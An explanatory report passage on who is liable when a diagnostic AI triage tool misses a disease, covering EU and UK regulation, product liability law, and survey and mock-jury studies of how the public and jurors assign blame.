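The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. Manufacturers will have to check their training data for bias, among other things, and hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee the tool. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act separately lists as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients,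 so the maker of a triage tool would be wise to prepare for 2027.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic AI under its general rules for medical devices. The deadlines in the table have applied in Great Britain since June 2025, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Hospital staff can report a misread directly to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. In September 2025, the agency launched a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes US and UK officials discussing rules better suited to generative AI, so the way the UK regulates language models may change too.

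### Who may have to answer for the woman's injury

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* separates accountability for AI into legal liability for harm, the clinician's duty to review the output, the hospital's duty to choose and monitor the tool, and the supplier's duties of accuracy and openness. In one study it reviews, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 that were missed.

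More than one party could be at fault for the woman's delay, and a court would probably ask different questions about each:

| Party | Questions a court might ask |
|---|---|
| Maker | Did it test the tool on patients without chest pain, and did it tell buyers about the 45%? |
| Hospital | Did it test the tool on its own patients? Why could an unflagged patient wait four hours? Had it ignored earlier misses? |
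| Nurse and doctor | Would a careful colleague have ordered a troponin test for these symptoms, whatever the screen showed? |

In the United States, clinicians are in practice the most exposed to liability. AJMC (2026), a trade publication on managed care, explains that malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, and that no federal statute divides responsibility when AI influences care. The EU is making it easier to sue manufacturers through a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

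There seems to be no leading judgment yet on who pays when a diagnostic AI tool misses a disease. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle privately or take years. The closest evidence is *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition*, which analyses 17 disputes over AI that diagnoses children. It concludes that the wrong party was held liable in 11 of them, for example a hospital for a software defect. These figures need caution because the study counts 12 disputes as misdiagnoses but assigns a cause of misdiagnosis to all 17.

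### Whom the public blames

There are few court judgments to go by, so researchers have asked people how they would react to hypothetical cases. In a 2021 survey, *Public vs physician views of liability for artificial intelligence in health care*, 66% of the US public and 57% of physicians thought the physician should be liable for an error in care that involved AI. Fewer (33% of the public and 44% of physicians) thought the company that sold the AI should be liable.

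People also blame hospitals. Cambridge Judge Business School describes a 2026 study by Choi, Kim and colleagues, *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*. Participants held the hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. A second experiment compared three arrangements: the AI did the main task under light supervision, the AI went first and a doctor reviewed its output, or the doctor formed an independent assessment and took the AI's output into account. Participants blamed the hospital least in the third.

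These are reactions to stories, and real patients may behave differently. The results also give a hospital an incentive to keep quiet about the tool when it explains the injury to the woman, or to claim that a nurse who glanced at the screen for ten seconds worked closely with the AI. Either would probably make matters worse if the records later showed what had happened.

The mock-jury study that Penn State describes suggests a more honest form of protection. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed although the AI had correctly marked the scan as abnormal. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning. A nurse who records her own view before she sees the tool's output might be protected in the same way,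 and the earlier calculations also favoured this order for medical reasons.

The study doesn't cover the woman's case, where the tool raised no alarm and the nurse agreed. In earlier work with the same story, the team found that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with the AI than for disagreeing with it. If real jurors judge the same way, clinicians have a legal reason to defer to a tool even when they doubt it. But participants were also more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A hospital that puts the tool's error rates on the screen and in its written policy may therefore make overruling the tool safer for a nurse and her patients.
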